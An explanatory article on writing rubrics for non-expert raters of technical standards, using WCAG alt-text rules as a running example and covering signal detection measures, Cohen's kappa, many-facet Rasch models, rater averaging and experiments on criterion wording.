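# Rubrics for non-expert raters applying an unfamiliar technical standard

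## What a non-expert rater is asked to do

A rubric for non-expert raters is a set of written criteria for scoring work against a technical standard from a field in which the raters have no training. The work might be a bridge, a restaurant kitchen, a web page, or an AI model's answer to a medical question. Specialists usually write the standard, and tend to write it for other specialists, so they leave out much of what a reader needs to apply it. A non-expert rater has only the text and any explanation added to it.

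A standard is all the requirements against which people judge the work. A criterion is one requirement that a rater scores, and a rubric is the rater's set of criteria, with the score levels and the rules for combining scores. An anchor is a description or example that defines one score level. A clarification is text or a set of examples added to a criterion to settle how it applies in doubtful cases. "Non-expert" refers only to the field of the standard, so a nurse who scores web pages is a non-expert however much she knows about medicine.

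### An example: the images on a web page

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. W3C issued the current version, WCAG 2.2, in 2023. ISO/IEC also publishes it as an international standard, *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025). W3C calls the individual requirements "success criteria".

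Success criterion 1.1.1 covers pictures and other content that is not text. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, all such content presented to the user must have "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose", apart from a list of exceptions. This mainly helps people who cannot see the image and use a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. Web authors usually put the text in the alt attribute of the image's code, so people call it "alt text".

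Suppose an AI model has written a web page for a travel agency, and someone who has never read WCAG must judge whether the page's five images pass WCAG criterion 1.1.1. Most of the images are adapted from cases in W3C's guidance.

| Image | Alt text in the code | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline logo in the form of a red, white and blue bird | "red, white, and blue bird" | No |
| Globe that links to the International Travel section | "globe" | No |
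| Photograph of a tropical greenhouse, there for atmosphere | Empty (the attribute is present, with nothing in it) | Yes |
| Ornamental swirl in a corner | Missing (there is no attribute) | No |
| Bar chart of visitors in June, July and August | "Bar chart: July had the most visitors" | Unclear from the criterion alone |

The rater has to find the relevant feature, understand the criterion's terms, decide whether the case falls under it, and choose a score. A person without the background can make a mistake at any of these steps.

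### Finding the feature

Alt text does not normally appear on the screen, so a sighted visitor sees no description of either the greenhouse or the swirl. In the code, the greenhouse has an empty alt attribute and the swirl has no alt attribute. An empty attribute makes a screen reader skip the image. If the attribute is missing, some screen readers will announce the image's file name instead, as W3C's *Decorative Images* explains. The test rule in W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name* therefore passes an image with an empty attribute and fails one with no attribute.

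A rater who only looks at the page will therefore pass the swirl without noticing that there was anything to judge. They need a way to see the alt text, and better wording of the criterion would not help them much. W3C's *Image Alternative Text*, a plain-language guide to the same check, provides a browser bookmark that marks each image whose alt text is missing or empty.

### Understanding the terms

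Some of the terms have technical meanings that a newcomer might not expect. W3C's definition of "non-text content" includes emoticons and drawings made of typed characters as well as pictures. A "text alternative" must be linked to the image in a way that software can detect, so a caption merely placed under the picture does not qualify.

"Equivalent purpose" is probably the phrase more likely to mislead raters, because both words are familiar. A lay reader will naturally take it to mean an accurate description, and so would pass alt text that correctly describes an airline's logo as a red, white and blue bird. But the logo is on the page to identify the airline, so its alt text has to do that too. W3C's working draft *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives this example and another, a paper clip icon showing that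 a message has a file attached. The right alt text there is "attachment", not "paper clip".

The globe fails for the same reason. On a travel site, where it links to the international section, W3C gives "International Travel" as the right text, but the same image on a university's site should have "International Campuses". A rater therefore can't determine the right text from the image alone. Raters can also recognize that a term such as "programmatically determined" is unfamiliar and look it up, but they may misread "equivalent purpose" without noticing.

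### Deciding whether the case falls under the criterion

The exceptions to 1.1.1 are longer than the requirement itself. Buttons and other controls need a name that describes their purpose. Audio, video, works meant to create a sensory experience, and tests that would be invalid as text (such as a hearing test) need at least a label that identifies them. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a site uses to block automated programs, needs a description of its purpose and a second version that relies on a different sense. Pure decoration needs no description, but its code must let screen readers and similar software ignore it.

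The greenhouse photograph is decorative, so screen readers should ignore it. A rater who has absorbed only the main sentence will see an image without a description and wrongly fail it. Adding a text such as "spacer" or "image" would make the page worse, and W3C lists doing so as a failure, because people then have to listen to words that tell them nothing.

The rater must also decide whether the exception applies. W3C defines pure decoration as "serving only an aesthetic purpose, providing no information, and having no functionality", and whether a photograph provides information depends on why it is there. If the greenhouse picture were meant to identify a plant, W3C would probably treat it as informative, and an empty alt attribute would then be a defect. The same tutorial calls the choice a judgement "that only the author can make". Guy Hickling, writing on a W3C mailing list in 2022,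 objected that testers cannot know what the author was thinking, so they cannot tell a considered decision from the carelessness of a developer who does not understand screen readers. In doubtful cases, he would let the user decide what is useful. His objection applies even more strongly to the travel page, because an AI model wrote it and there may be no author for the rater to ask.

### Choosing a score

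The rater must still decide how much description is enough. The chart's alt text gives the type of chart and its main point but none of the figures. For a similar chart, W3C describes a short label and a longer description that summarises the data and trends, with a table of the numbers where practical. It does not say when a less detailed description stops being equivalent. The amount of detail needed also depends on context. For a photograph of two leaders shaking hands, the alt text in a news story need only give their names and mention the handshake, while on a site about the subtleties of diplomacy it should also describe the room and their expressions.

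The rater then has to combine judgments about five images into one answer for the page. Criterion 1.1.1 applies to all non-text content, so the page fails if even one image lacks an adequate text alternative. Someone used to school marks might well pass a page where nineteen of twenty images are fine, and they couldn't tell from the phrase "serves the equivalent purpose" that this is wrong.

Clarifications can correct some of these errors, but each covers only certain cases. According to the checklist in W3C's plain-language guide, an image that works as a link should have text describing the destination, which resolves the globe example. The detail of a chart should also appear somewhere on the page or behind a link, so the doubtful chart would fail if the page had neither. The checklist has no entry for CAPTCHAs or for tests that text would spoil, so a rater who relied on it alone would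 have no guidance on either.

Worked examples leave a different kind of gap. W3C's test rule *Image accessible name is descriptive* includes passing and failing examples. For an image of W3C's logo, the text "W3C logo" passes and "ERCIM logo", which names another organisation, fails. In every failing example, the text is false. A rater who generalised from these examples would learn to fail false descriptions but would still pass the bird example, whose description is true but useless.

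### Words for describing the scores

Suppose an accessibility specialist has also recorded an answer for each of the five images. These answers are the reference judgements, which an organisation uses to check its raters. They can be wrong, as the dispute over decorative images shows, and a second specialist might reasonably read the greenhouse photograph differently.

Accuracy is how often a rater's score matches the reference judgement, and agreement is how often raters give the same item the same score. The two are easy to confuse. Two lay raters who both take "equivalent purpose" to mean "accurate description" will both pass the bird and the globe, so they will agree perfectly on those images and get them wrong. Rubrics are particularly prone to this problem because an ambiguous phrase can lead everyone who reads it to the same mistake. Raters will also sometimes agree by luck, especially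 when there are only two possible answers. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Reliability is how far the scores would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. If one person fails the chart on Monday and passes it on Friday, the scores are to that extent unreliable, regardless of which is right. Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower, or to reject more, than other raters do. A severe rater may understand every term in the criterion but want more text than their colleagues do. Calibration means bringing raters' use of the scale into line with the reference judgements through training, examples or feedback on their scores.

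### Formats for the rating

W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2007) defines a WCAG success criterion as a testable statement that is "either true or false" of a given piece of content. This yes/no format is quick to use and easy to act on, but it does not distinguish content that nearly passes from content that is missing. Some yes/no schemes add a third answer for cases where the question does not apply. For example, W3C's rule on descriptive names covers only images that already have some text, so a rater marks an image with an empty alt attribute "inapplicable" instead of passing or failing it.

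A multi-level scale keeps more information than a two-level one. For alt text, level 0 might mean that there is none, level 1 that it describes how the image looks but misses its purpose, level 2 that it conveys the purpose but leaves out something important, and level 3 that nothing important is missing. On this scale the bird gets a 1 and the chart perhaps a 2. However, the rater now has to place three boundaries instead of one, and without good anchors has to guess where each one falls.

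In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two versions and picks the better one. AI developers often collect judgements on their models' answers this way. This largely removes the threshold problem, since a person can tell that "International Travel" is more helpful than "globe" without knowing where the pass mark is. But the choice only ranks the two versions, and the better one may still fail the standard.

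In any format, an organisation can ask raters for a single overall score or a separate score on each criterion. A rater giving an overall score weighs the criteria privately, so an attractive layout might make up for poor alt text without anyone finding out. Separate scores show which criteria a page fails, but the organisation needs an explicit rule for combining them. Under WCAG, a page conforms only if it satisfies every criterion at the chosen level, whereas a rubric that averaged the scores could give a respectable mark to a page that failed one.

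### Why organisations use non-experts, and what depends on the scores

W3C does not expect a novice to carry out a full evaluation. Its *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) assumes that evaluators have a solid understanding of WCAG, accessible design, assistive technologies such as screen readers, and how people with different disabilities use digital products. In its 2020 draft, W3C expected demand for specialists to exceed supply in the near term. It also pointed to the time and cost of manually testing large sites, some of which change hundreds or thousands of times a second. Software can do some of the checks, such as spotting a missing alt attribute, but according to W3C's *About ACT Rules*, checking every aspect of a criterion typically requires human testers.

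An organisation with many web pages and only two accessibility specialists may give non-specialists a rubric and have them do most of the checking. AI developers face much the same pressure when they need people to judge large numbers of answers about medicine, law or engineering, because a doctor's time, for example, is expensive and hard to book. W3C's *Easy Checks* gives beginners a set of quick first checks, but warns that a page can seem to pass them and still have significant barriers.

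People then use the scores to make decisions. W3C's *WCAG-EM Overview* lists several occasions for an evaluation, including a final check before release, a purchase, and regular monitoring of a site. A false pass at any of these points leaves the defect in place, so a blind visitor to the travel page hears "globe" at the link to International Travel. After a false failure, someone has to work on a repair that wasn't needed. The stakes can be higher in other fields, where a bad enough score may close a bridge or a kitchen.

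When the scores become training data for an AI model, a misreading of the standard also affects pages that the raters never saw. If they fail every page on which a decorative image lacks a description, training on their scores will tend to push the model towards describing every decorative image on the pages it writes. The same misreading can also distort a published evaluation, and a reader who sees only that a model passed 80% of the time can't tell what the raters took "equivalent purpose" to mean.

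## How a written criterion becomes a score, and how agreement is measured

A rater's decision to fail an image depends partly on whether they can see a defect and partly on how readily they fail images when in doubt. A clarification can change either. The percentage of correct scores combines the two, so researchers need measures that separate them.

### Discernment and strictness

Signal detection theory provides such measures. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and David Green and John Swets gave the standard account in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection among its later uses. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes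 it as one of the two theories researchers use most to study inspection. The other covers visual search, the stage at which the sighted rater fails to notice a missing alt attribute. Signal detection theory covers the decision that follows the search.

Suppose each image gives the rater some impression of how bad its alt text is, and the rater fails the image if that impression is stronger than a private threshold. (Psychologists call this threshold the "criterion", which is different from a rubric's written criterion.) Images with defective alt text make a worse impression on average, but some bad text looks fine and the rater's attention varies. The impressions made by defective and acceptable images therefore overlap, so the rater will make some mistakes wherever the threshold lies.

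An analyst can estimate both quantities from two proportions. H is the share of defective images that the rater fails, and F is the share of sound images that the rater fails. Both depend on reference judgements, since someone has to say which images are defective. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. Then:

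d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that defective and sound images make. A rater who can't tell them apart has a d' of 0. The second, c, measures where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A rater with a negative c leans towards failing images, and one with a positive c leans towards passing them. A positive c is conventionally called "conservative", which can mislead in inspection, where it describes a lenient rater who is reluctant to reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models' decisions about when to act, follows this convention. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

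Suppose a lay rater has been failing any image whose alt text seems short. The organisation adds a clarification to the criterion: "A short text can pass if it does the same job as the image." The rater then scores a comparable set of images.

| | Before the clarification | After it |
|---|---|---|
| H, share of defective images failed | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| F, share of sound images failed | 0.50 | 0.31 |
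| z(H) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| z(F) | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| d' | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | −0.50 | 0.00 |

After the clarification, the rater fails fewer images with good alt text, but also fewer with defective alt text. Since d' is unchanged, the clarification has made the rater less strict but no better at telling good alt text from bad.

Accuracy would give a different impression, depending on how many of the images are defective. If 20 of every 100 are defective, the clarification raises the rater's accuracy from 57% to 69%. If 80 of every 100 are defective, it lowers accuracy from 77% to 69%. An organisation that tested the clarification on mostly good images would keep it, and one that tested it on mostly defective images would reject it, even though the rater behaves the same way in both cases.

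A change in strictness can still be worthwhile. If 20 of every 100 images are defective, the clarification prevents about 15 needless failures but lets through about 3 more defects. That is an improvement unless a missed defect is more than about five times as bad as a needless repair. The organisation can use signal detection theory to see this trade-off, but not to determine how bad either mistake is.

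Some evidence suggests that real instructions work this way. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses by Thomas and Hogue (1976) of jury instructions that define "reasonable doubt". The definitions affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty from innocent defendants. This is about the closest parallel in the older literature to clarifying a vague term in a rubric, though jurors weigh testimony and have no list of criteria to score.

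*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews several early applications that show why the distinction matters in practice. Lusted (1971) found that radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays differed in their thresholds, not in their ability to see disease, but that paramedical staff were less able to see it. Telling the radiologists how cautious to be might reduce their disagreement, but it would do little for the paramedical staff, who needed to learn what disease looks like on an X-ray.

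Sheehan and Drury (1971), whose study Embrey also describes, gave inspectors batches of steel hooks in which a fifth were defective. Most of the inspectors rarely rejected a good hook but missed many bad ones, even though missed defects were the more expensive mistake. One inspector's results did not fit this pattern, and the researchers found that she was rejecting many good hooks for a surface blemish she should have ignored. She probably needed a one-sentence clarification about blemishes, while her colleagues needed to be stricter.

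The formulas separate discernment from strictness cleanly only if the impressions from both groups of items follow normal curves with the same spread, and nobody can check this from pass/fail scores alone. Embrey criticises Wallack and Adams (1969), an early study of seven electrical cable inspectors, for reporting d' without checking whether the data fitted these assumptions. When he examined their plotted data, the assumption of equal spread did not hold.

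Defects can also come in distinct kinds. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which uses signal detection theory to infer the thresholds of people who label online content, warns that the simple model gives wrong estimates when the impressions form three clusters instead of two. This could easily happen with alt text. An image with no alt text makes a very bad impression on someone who has a tool to find it, while "red, white, and blue bird" makes a good impression on nearly every lay reader, so a single d' would not describe how well raters detect either defect.

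The theory is also relevant to choosing a rating format. On a multi-level scale, a rater can be strict about one threshold and lenient about another. In a pairwise choice, under the same assumptions, a rater with a d' of 1 would pick the sound text over the defective one about 76% of the time, however strictly they judge single texts.

### Agreement, kappa and a shared mistake

Most organisations have reference judgements for only a small sample of their items. For the rest they can check only whether raters agree with each other. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa for this purpose in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

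kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both raters give the same score. The expected agreement, pe, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned scores at random while keeping their own overall pass rate. Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieve.

Suppose an accessibility specialist reviews 100 images and fails 20 because their text is missing or very thin. Two lay raters think "equivalent purpose" means "describes everything visible", so they fail every text that leaves out a visible detail. This misreading is stricter than the one that passes the bird logo. Each rater fails 50 images, including the specialist's 20, which fail on either reading. Both raters fail the same 46 images and pass another 46, and each fails a different 4 of the remaining 8.

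Their observed agreement is 92%. Since each fails half the images, chance agreement is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which most organisations would be happy with. But each rater fails 30 images that the specialist passes, so each matches the specialist on only 70 images, and each rater's kappa with the specialist is 0.40.

Agreement is high because both raters apply the same wrong rule, which is fairly easy to apply. If the organisation explains the phrase properly to one of them, that rater will become more accurate but will agree less with the other. An organisation that tracked only agreement would conclude that the explanation had done harm.

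Signal detection theory would not reveal the misreading either. The raters have an H of 1 and an F of 0.375. Because z(1) is infinite, an analyst would normally subtract half an image from the 20 correct failures, a common correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe. That gives a d' of about 2.3 and a c of about −0.8, so the raters look discerning and rather strict. A supervisor might tell them to be more lenient, when they need to be told what the phrase means. To find the misreading, someone has to look at the sound images they failed and notice that all of them have short texts.

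Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction when defects are rare. Suppose two raters check another 100 images. They both pass 90, both fail 2, and disagree on 8, with each rater failing 4 of those 8.

| | Shared misreading | Rare defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 46 | 2 |
| Both pass | 46 | 90 |
| Split | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

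Each rater now passes 94% of the images, so they would agree on about 89% of them by chance. Their actual agreement is about 3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.

The effect is large in real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reworks a study in which two examiners gave a yes or no verdict on each of 60 eyes and agreed on 53, or 88%. Almost all of the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the shared verdicts into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" leaves agreement at 88% but raises kappa to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even fall below zero when raters never agree on the rarer category. With 92 shared passes, no shared failures and 8 disagreements, it would be −0.04.

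Some statisticians therefore prefer other measures. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* compares kappa with AC1, a coefficient by Kilem Gwet that assumes raters rarely agree by chance when one category dominates. Kappa drops noticeably once the more common category exceeds about 60% of items, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. For the rare-defect images above, AC1 is about 0.91.

That number is probably too reassuring. At least one rater failed 10 of those images, and the other rater agreed on only 2 of them. If the job is to find defects, this is poor performance, and the 90 easy passes should not hide it. The low kappa is a fair warning here, but it does not justify comparing the two columns of the table and concluding that the raters who misread the criterion are better. An organisation can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the counts along with kappa. For rubrics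 with several categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends also calculating each category's contribution, because an overall figure can hide a problem in one of them.

The same care applies when kappa measures accuracy against reference labels. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested an automated grader on 100 chatbot conversations. The grader matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced a match in about 64% of cases.

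### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Kappa shows how much two raters differ, but not whether one of them is simply harder to please. If the strict rater happens to score one AI model's answers and the lenient rater scores another's, the second model will look better for no good reason. The many-facet Rasch model is the usual way to correct for this. John Michael Linacre set it out in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (1989), building on a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had devised for tests. In a common form it is:

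log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular item the score k on a particular criterion. The left side is therefore the log of the odds that the rater chooses k over the score just below it. Four things determine those odds:

- θ is the quality of the item. Better work raises the odds of the higher score.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others.
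- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ(k) is the height of the step from k − 1 to k. Going from "adequate" to "excellent" may take more than going from "poor" to "adequate".

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this form to human ratings of written summaries and, separately, to ratings by language models. The signs need checking in each application. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the model on a hate-speech scale where a higher score means a more hateful comment, so their "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

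Suppose raters use the four-level scale for alt text to score the earlier bar chart, whose text gives only its main point. The chart's quality is 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0, and the step from level 1 to level 2 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of giving a 2 rather than a 1 are 1.0, so when choosing between those two levels, they will give the chart a 2 about 73% of the time. For a severe rater with a severity of 1.0, the log-odds are −0.5, and they will give it a 2 about 38% of the time. The two raters may understand the criterion equally well.

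With enough scores, an analyst can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it. The raters must be linked by items they scored in common, either directly or through other raters. Without these links, an analyst can't tell whether one rater's low scores come from strictness or from a bad batch of pages. When both conditions are met, the model makes scores from different raters comparable even if the raters disagree systematically, which kappa can't do.

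But the correction works only if a rater's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that analysts usually treat severity as constant across the people or items a rater scores and across the order of scoring. Raters may be harsher on some items than on others, and their severity may drift as they work. Newer versions of the model relax one or more of these assumptions but have more quantities to estimate. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) raises a more basic problem with the standard model, which treats all judges as competent and differing only in how often they pass people. The paper's alternative, the hierarchical rater model, gives each rater a separate value for the ability to tell good work from bad, much like d'.

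The model cannot correct for a misread criterion. The two raters in the kappa example are much too harsh on images with short but adequate text, and not harsh at all on images with long descriptions. If the model assigns these raters a high severity and adjusts for it, the scores of all their images rise by the same amount, so a long description still ranks above a short one that does its job equally well.

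If only a few raters have misread the criterion, an analyst can catch them, because their scores on certain images will be lower than their general severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol stress that users of Rasch models treat this kind of poor fit as information about the raters or the instrument, rather than adjusting the model until it fits. But if every rater has misread the criterion in the same way, the fit may be excellent, because the analyst estimates each image's quality from the raters' own scores. Those estimates will then measure completeness of description.

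The step heights can show a rubric writer when the levels are not working as a scale. They should rise in order, since it should take more to earn a 4 than a 3. In Sachdeva and Boudol's case, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, nine of which had five possible answers. The people who built the human scale had to merge answers on most of the questions, and kept only two levels for those about violence, dehumanisation and genocide. Raters were apparently not distinguishing consistently between the five levels, even though these were carefully labelled.

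Measuring agreement would not necessarily have revealed this problem. Sachdeva and Boudol also put the original questions to nine language models. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient like kappa but for any number of raters, was 0.76 for the models' answers to the violence question, yet the steps between the five answers were in no sensible order. This evidence comes from models, but the reasoning also applies to people, who can agree on which score to give while the scores between the extremes mean very little.

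### Averaging raters and combining criteria

Organisations often respond to unreliable raters by using more of them. How much this helps depends on how reliable a single rater is. For scores on a scale, the usual measure of this is an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in the scores (how spread out they are) that comes from differences between the items. If it is 0.40, then 40% of the variance comes from differences between the items and 60% from the raters and chance.

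Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss described six versions of the intraclass correlation in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), and a published figure means little unless the reader knows which version it is. Some versions count a steady difference in severity between raters as error. Others ignore it, so they equal 1 even if one rater always scores exactly a point below another. The versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of one rater's score or of the average of several raters' scores. The figure for the average is always higher when the single-rater figure lies between 0 and 1.

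The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910, for the related problem of how much a longer test improves reliability. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of n raters is:

n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With r at 0.40, averaging five raters gives a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6, or 0.77. Ten raters give 0.87, and it takes fourteen to reach 0.90, so the first few extra raters help much more than later ones. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Five raters lose attention at different moments and have different ideas of how much detail is enough, so the variance from raters and chance, which is 60% of the total for a single rater, shrinks to a fifth of its size. The formula assumes that these errors are independent, so averaging helps less when raters talk to each other while they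 score or all copy the most confident person.

Errors that all the raters share do not cancel. The formula counts them as real differences between pages, because they push every rater's score for a page in the same direction. Suppose that pages account for 40% of the variance in scores, with 25 points reflecting how well the alt text does its job and 15 reflecting only its length, which all the raters wrongly reward. The correlation between one rater's score and real quality is then 0.50. It rises to 0.69 with five raters but cannot exceed 0.79 however many are added, while reliability keeps climbing towards 1. An organisation in this position could spend its whole budget on extra raters and still get less accurate scores than it might have got by correcting one sentence in the rubric.

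The score also depends on the rules for combining criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a common scheme in which each criterion has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the criteria that the work meets divided by the total weight of all the positive criteria. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A page meets the first and fails the third, and the rater cannot tell whether it meets the second. If the organisation leaves out the undecided criterion, the page scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. If it counts the criterion as failed, the same answers give a score of 3 out of 6, or 0.50. Raters who lack the background to apply a criterion are likely to answer "cannot tell" often, so this rule, which a designer may have chosen quickly, can change the final score more than the wording of the criteria does.

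### Why the wording runs out

These measures describe how raters apply a criterion, but they do not explain why a carefully written criterion still leaves raters to guess. There are several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some terms are vague. Raters understand what "enough detail" means, but the phrase doesn't specify how much is enough, so each rater sets their own threshold. If they all apply their thresholds consistently, the result is a difference in severity, which averaging or a Rasch model can largely correct for. Anchors can also help by showing where the threshold should be.

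Other terms are unknown to the rater. If raters guess differently at the meaning, discernment and agreement both suffer, and the organisation will notice the disagreement. It probably won't notice if they all make the same wrong guess, as they may with "equivalent purpose". A definition can often fix this, but a specialist writing the rubric may not realise that one is needed, because the term has been clear to them for years.

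The hardest cases are those that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed them in *The Concept of Law* (1961) under the name "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car or a bus, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that studying the word "vehicle" won't settle this, because the people who made the rule could not anticipate every case. They had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than the convenience of motorists. Someone now has to decide whether it also matters more than the pleasure of children with toy cars, which the rule's makers had never considered.

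The greenhouse photograph on the AI-written travel page is such a case, because there may be no author's purpose from which to decide whether it is decorative. A rater who hesitates over it may therefore understand the criterion perfectly. The specialist who supplies the reference judgement must also choose, and if the rater chooses differently, the analyst will record an error.

Adding clarifications helps with the cases they cover. But Hart pointed out that rules for interpreting rules are themselves made of general words, which also need interpreting. If an organisation explains that an image is decorative when "the page would lose no information without it", raters will next disagree about whether the mood of a photograph is information. The organisation could fix the answer in advance, for example by ruling that every photograph needs a description. Raters would then agree more often,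 but blind visitors would have to listen to descriptions of decorative photographs. Hart thought that legal systems always have to compromise between rules that people can apply without fresh judgement and questions left open until a real case arises. More precise wording does not reliably improve consistency either, since some inspectors have applied broad standards more consistently than detailed ones.

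## Experiments that change the wording of the criteria

Researchers can test the effect of a criterion's wording by having similar groups of raters score the same items using different versions of the criterion. Most of these experiments use familiar material, such as social media posts or pictures of dogs, and few use a technical standard, so it is hard to know how large the effects would be among raters who don't know the field.

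### Asking about a fact or about a rule

An organisation could ask raters whether an image's alt text is vague, and fail every image that gets a yes. Or it could show them a rule against vague alt text and ask whether the image breaks it. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do.

The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each code, 20 people judged each of 2,000 images or comments under each of two conditions. All of them worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

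In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the participant reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and picked the features that justified their answer.

People who saw the rule found fewer violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap tended to be largest for doubtful items. Judgments differed significantly between the two conditions for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals on which people in the descriptive condition had disagreed substantially.

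One possible explanation is that the rule gave people context, since an outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the judgement was for, without showing them the rule. This group's answers still differed from the normative group's, and for meals and dogs the extra context made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about "violation" or "compliance", or whether participants judged the features before or after the rule.

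The gap might come partly from how the researchers combined the descriptive answers. If someone wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, three questions will produce a false violation for about 14% of items that have none of the features. However, people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which the combining rule cannot explain. This comparison is a useful but not fully independent check, because those people were choosing the features as reasons for a verdict.

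Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistake might harm someone, whereas a mistaken description of a meal only gets a fact wrong. In signal detection terms, the rule would have raised the threshold at which people report a violation without changing how well they can see sugar or skin. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no reference judgements from which to calculate H and F.

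A rubric writer who breaks a criterion into factual questions can make the scores stricter, even if the questions match the criterion exactly. When the researchers trained models on the descriptive answers and tested them on the normative ones, the models lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of their training labels had been noise.

### A short definition or full guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, varied the amount of guidance. They distinguish two aims that a project can have when it asks people to label text. Under what they call the descriptive paradigm, it wants each person's own view. Under the prescriptive paradigm, it wants everyone to apply a single view, which it sets out in guidelines. A rubric for a technical standard is clearly prescriptive. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive"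 more broadly and apply it to both paradigms, because either way the person classifies a text and does not directly judge whether it breaks a rule.)

The researchers randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

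| Question | Further text | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one. It did not improve agreement. Raters who read it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own opinions, so they were probably still using those opinions. That is understandable, since "abusive" is about as vague as "hateful". The detailed guidelines improved agreement a great deal.

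Kappa depends on how common each label is, but the three groups' levels of chance agreement are close enough to compare their kappas directly. The published figures imply a chance agreement of 0.67 for the group that gave its own views, 0.68 for the group with the definition, and 0.71 for the group with the guidelines.

The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. The researchers chose posts on which one of three earlier annotators had disagreed with the other two, and the low agreement left a lot of room for improvement. The prompts also differed in another way. The prompt with full guidelines asked people to disregard their personal feelings, and the prompt with the short definition, as printed in the paper, did not. This instruction seems unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it contributed.

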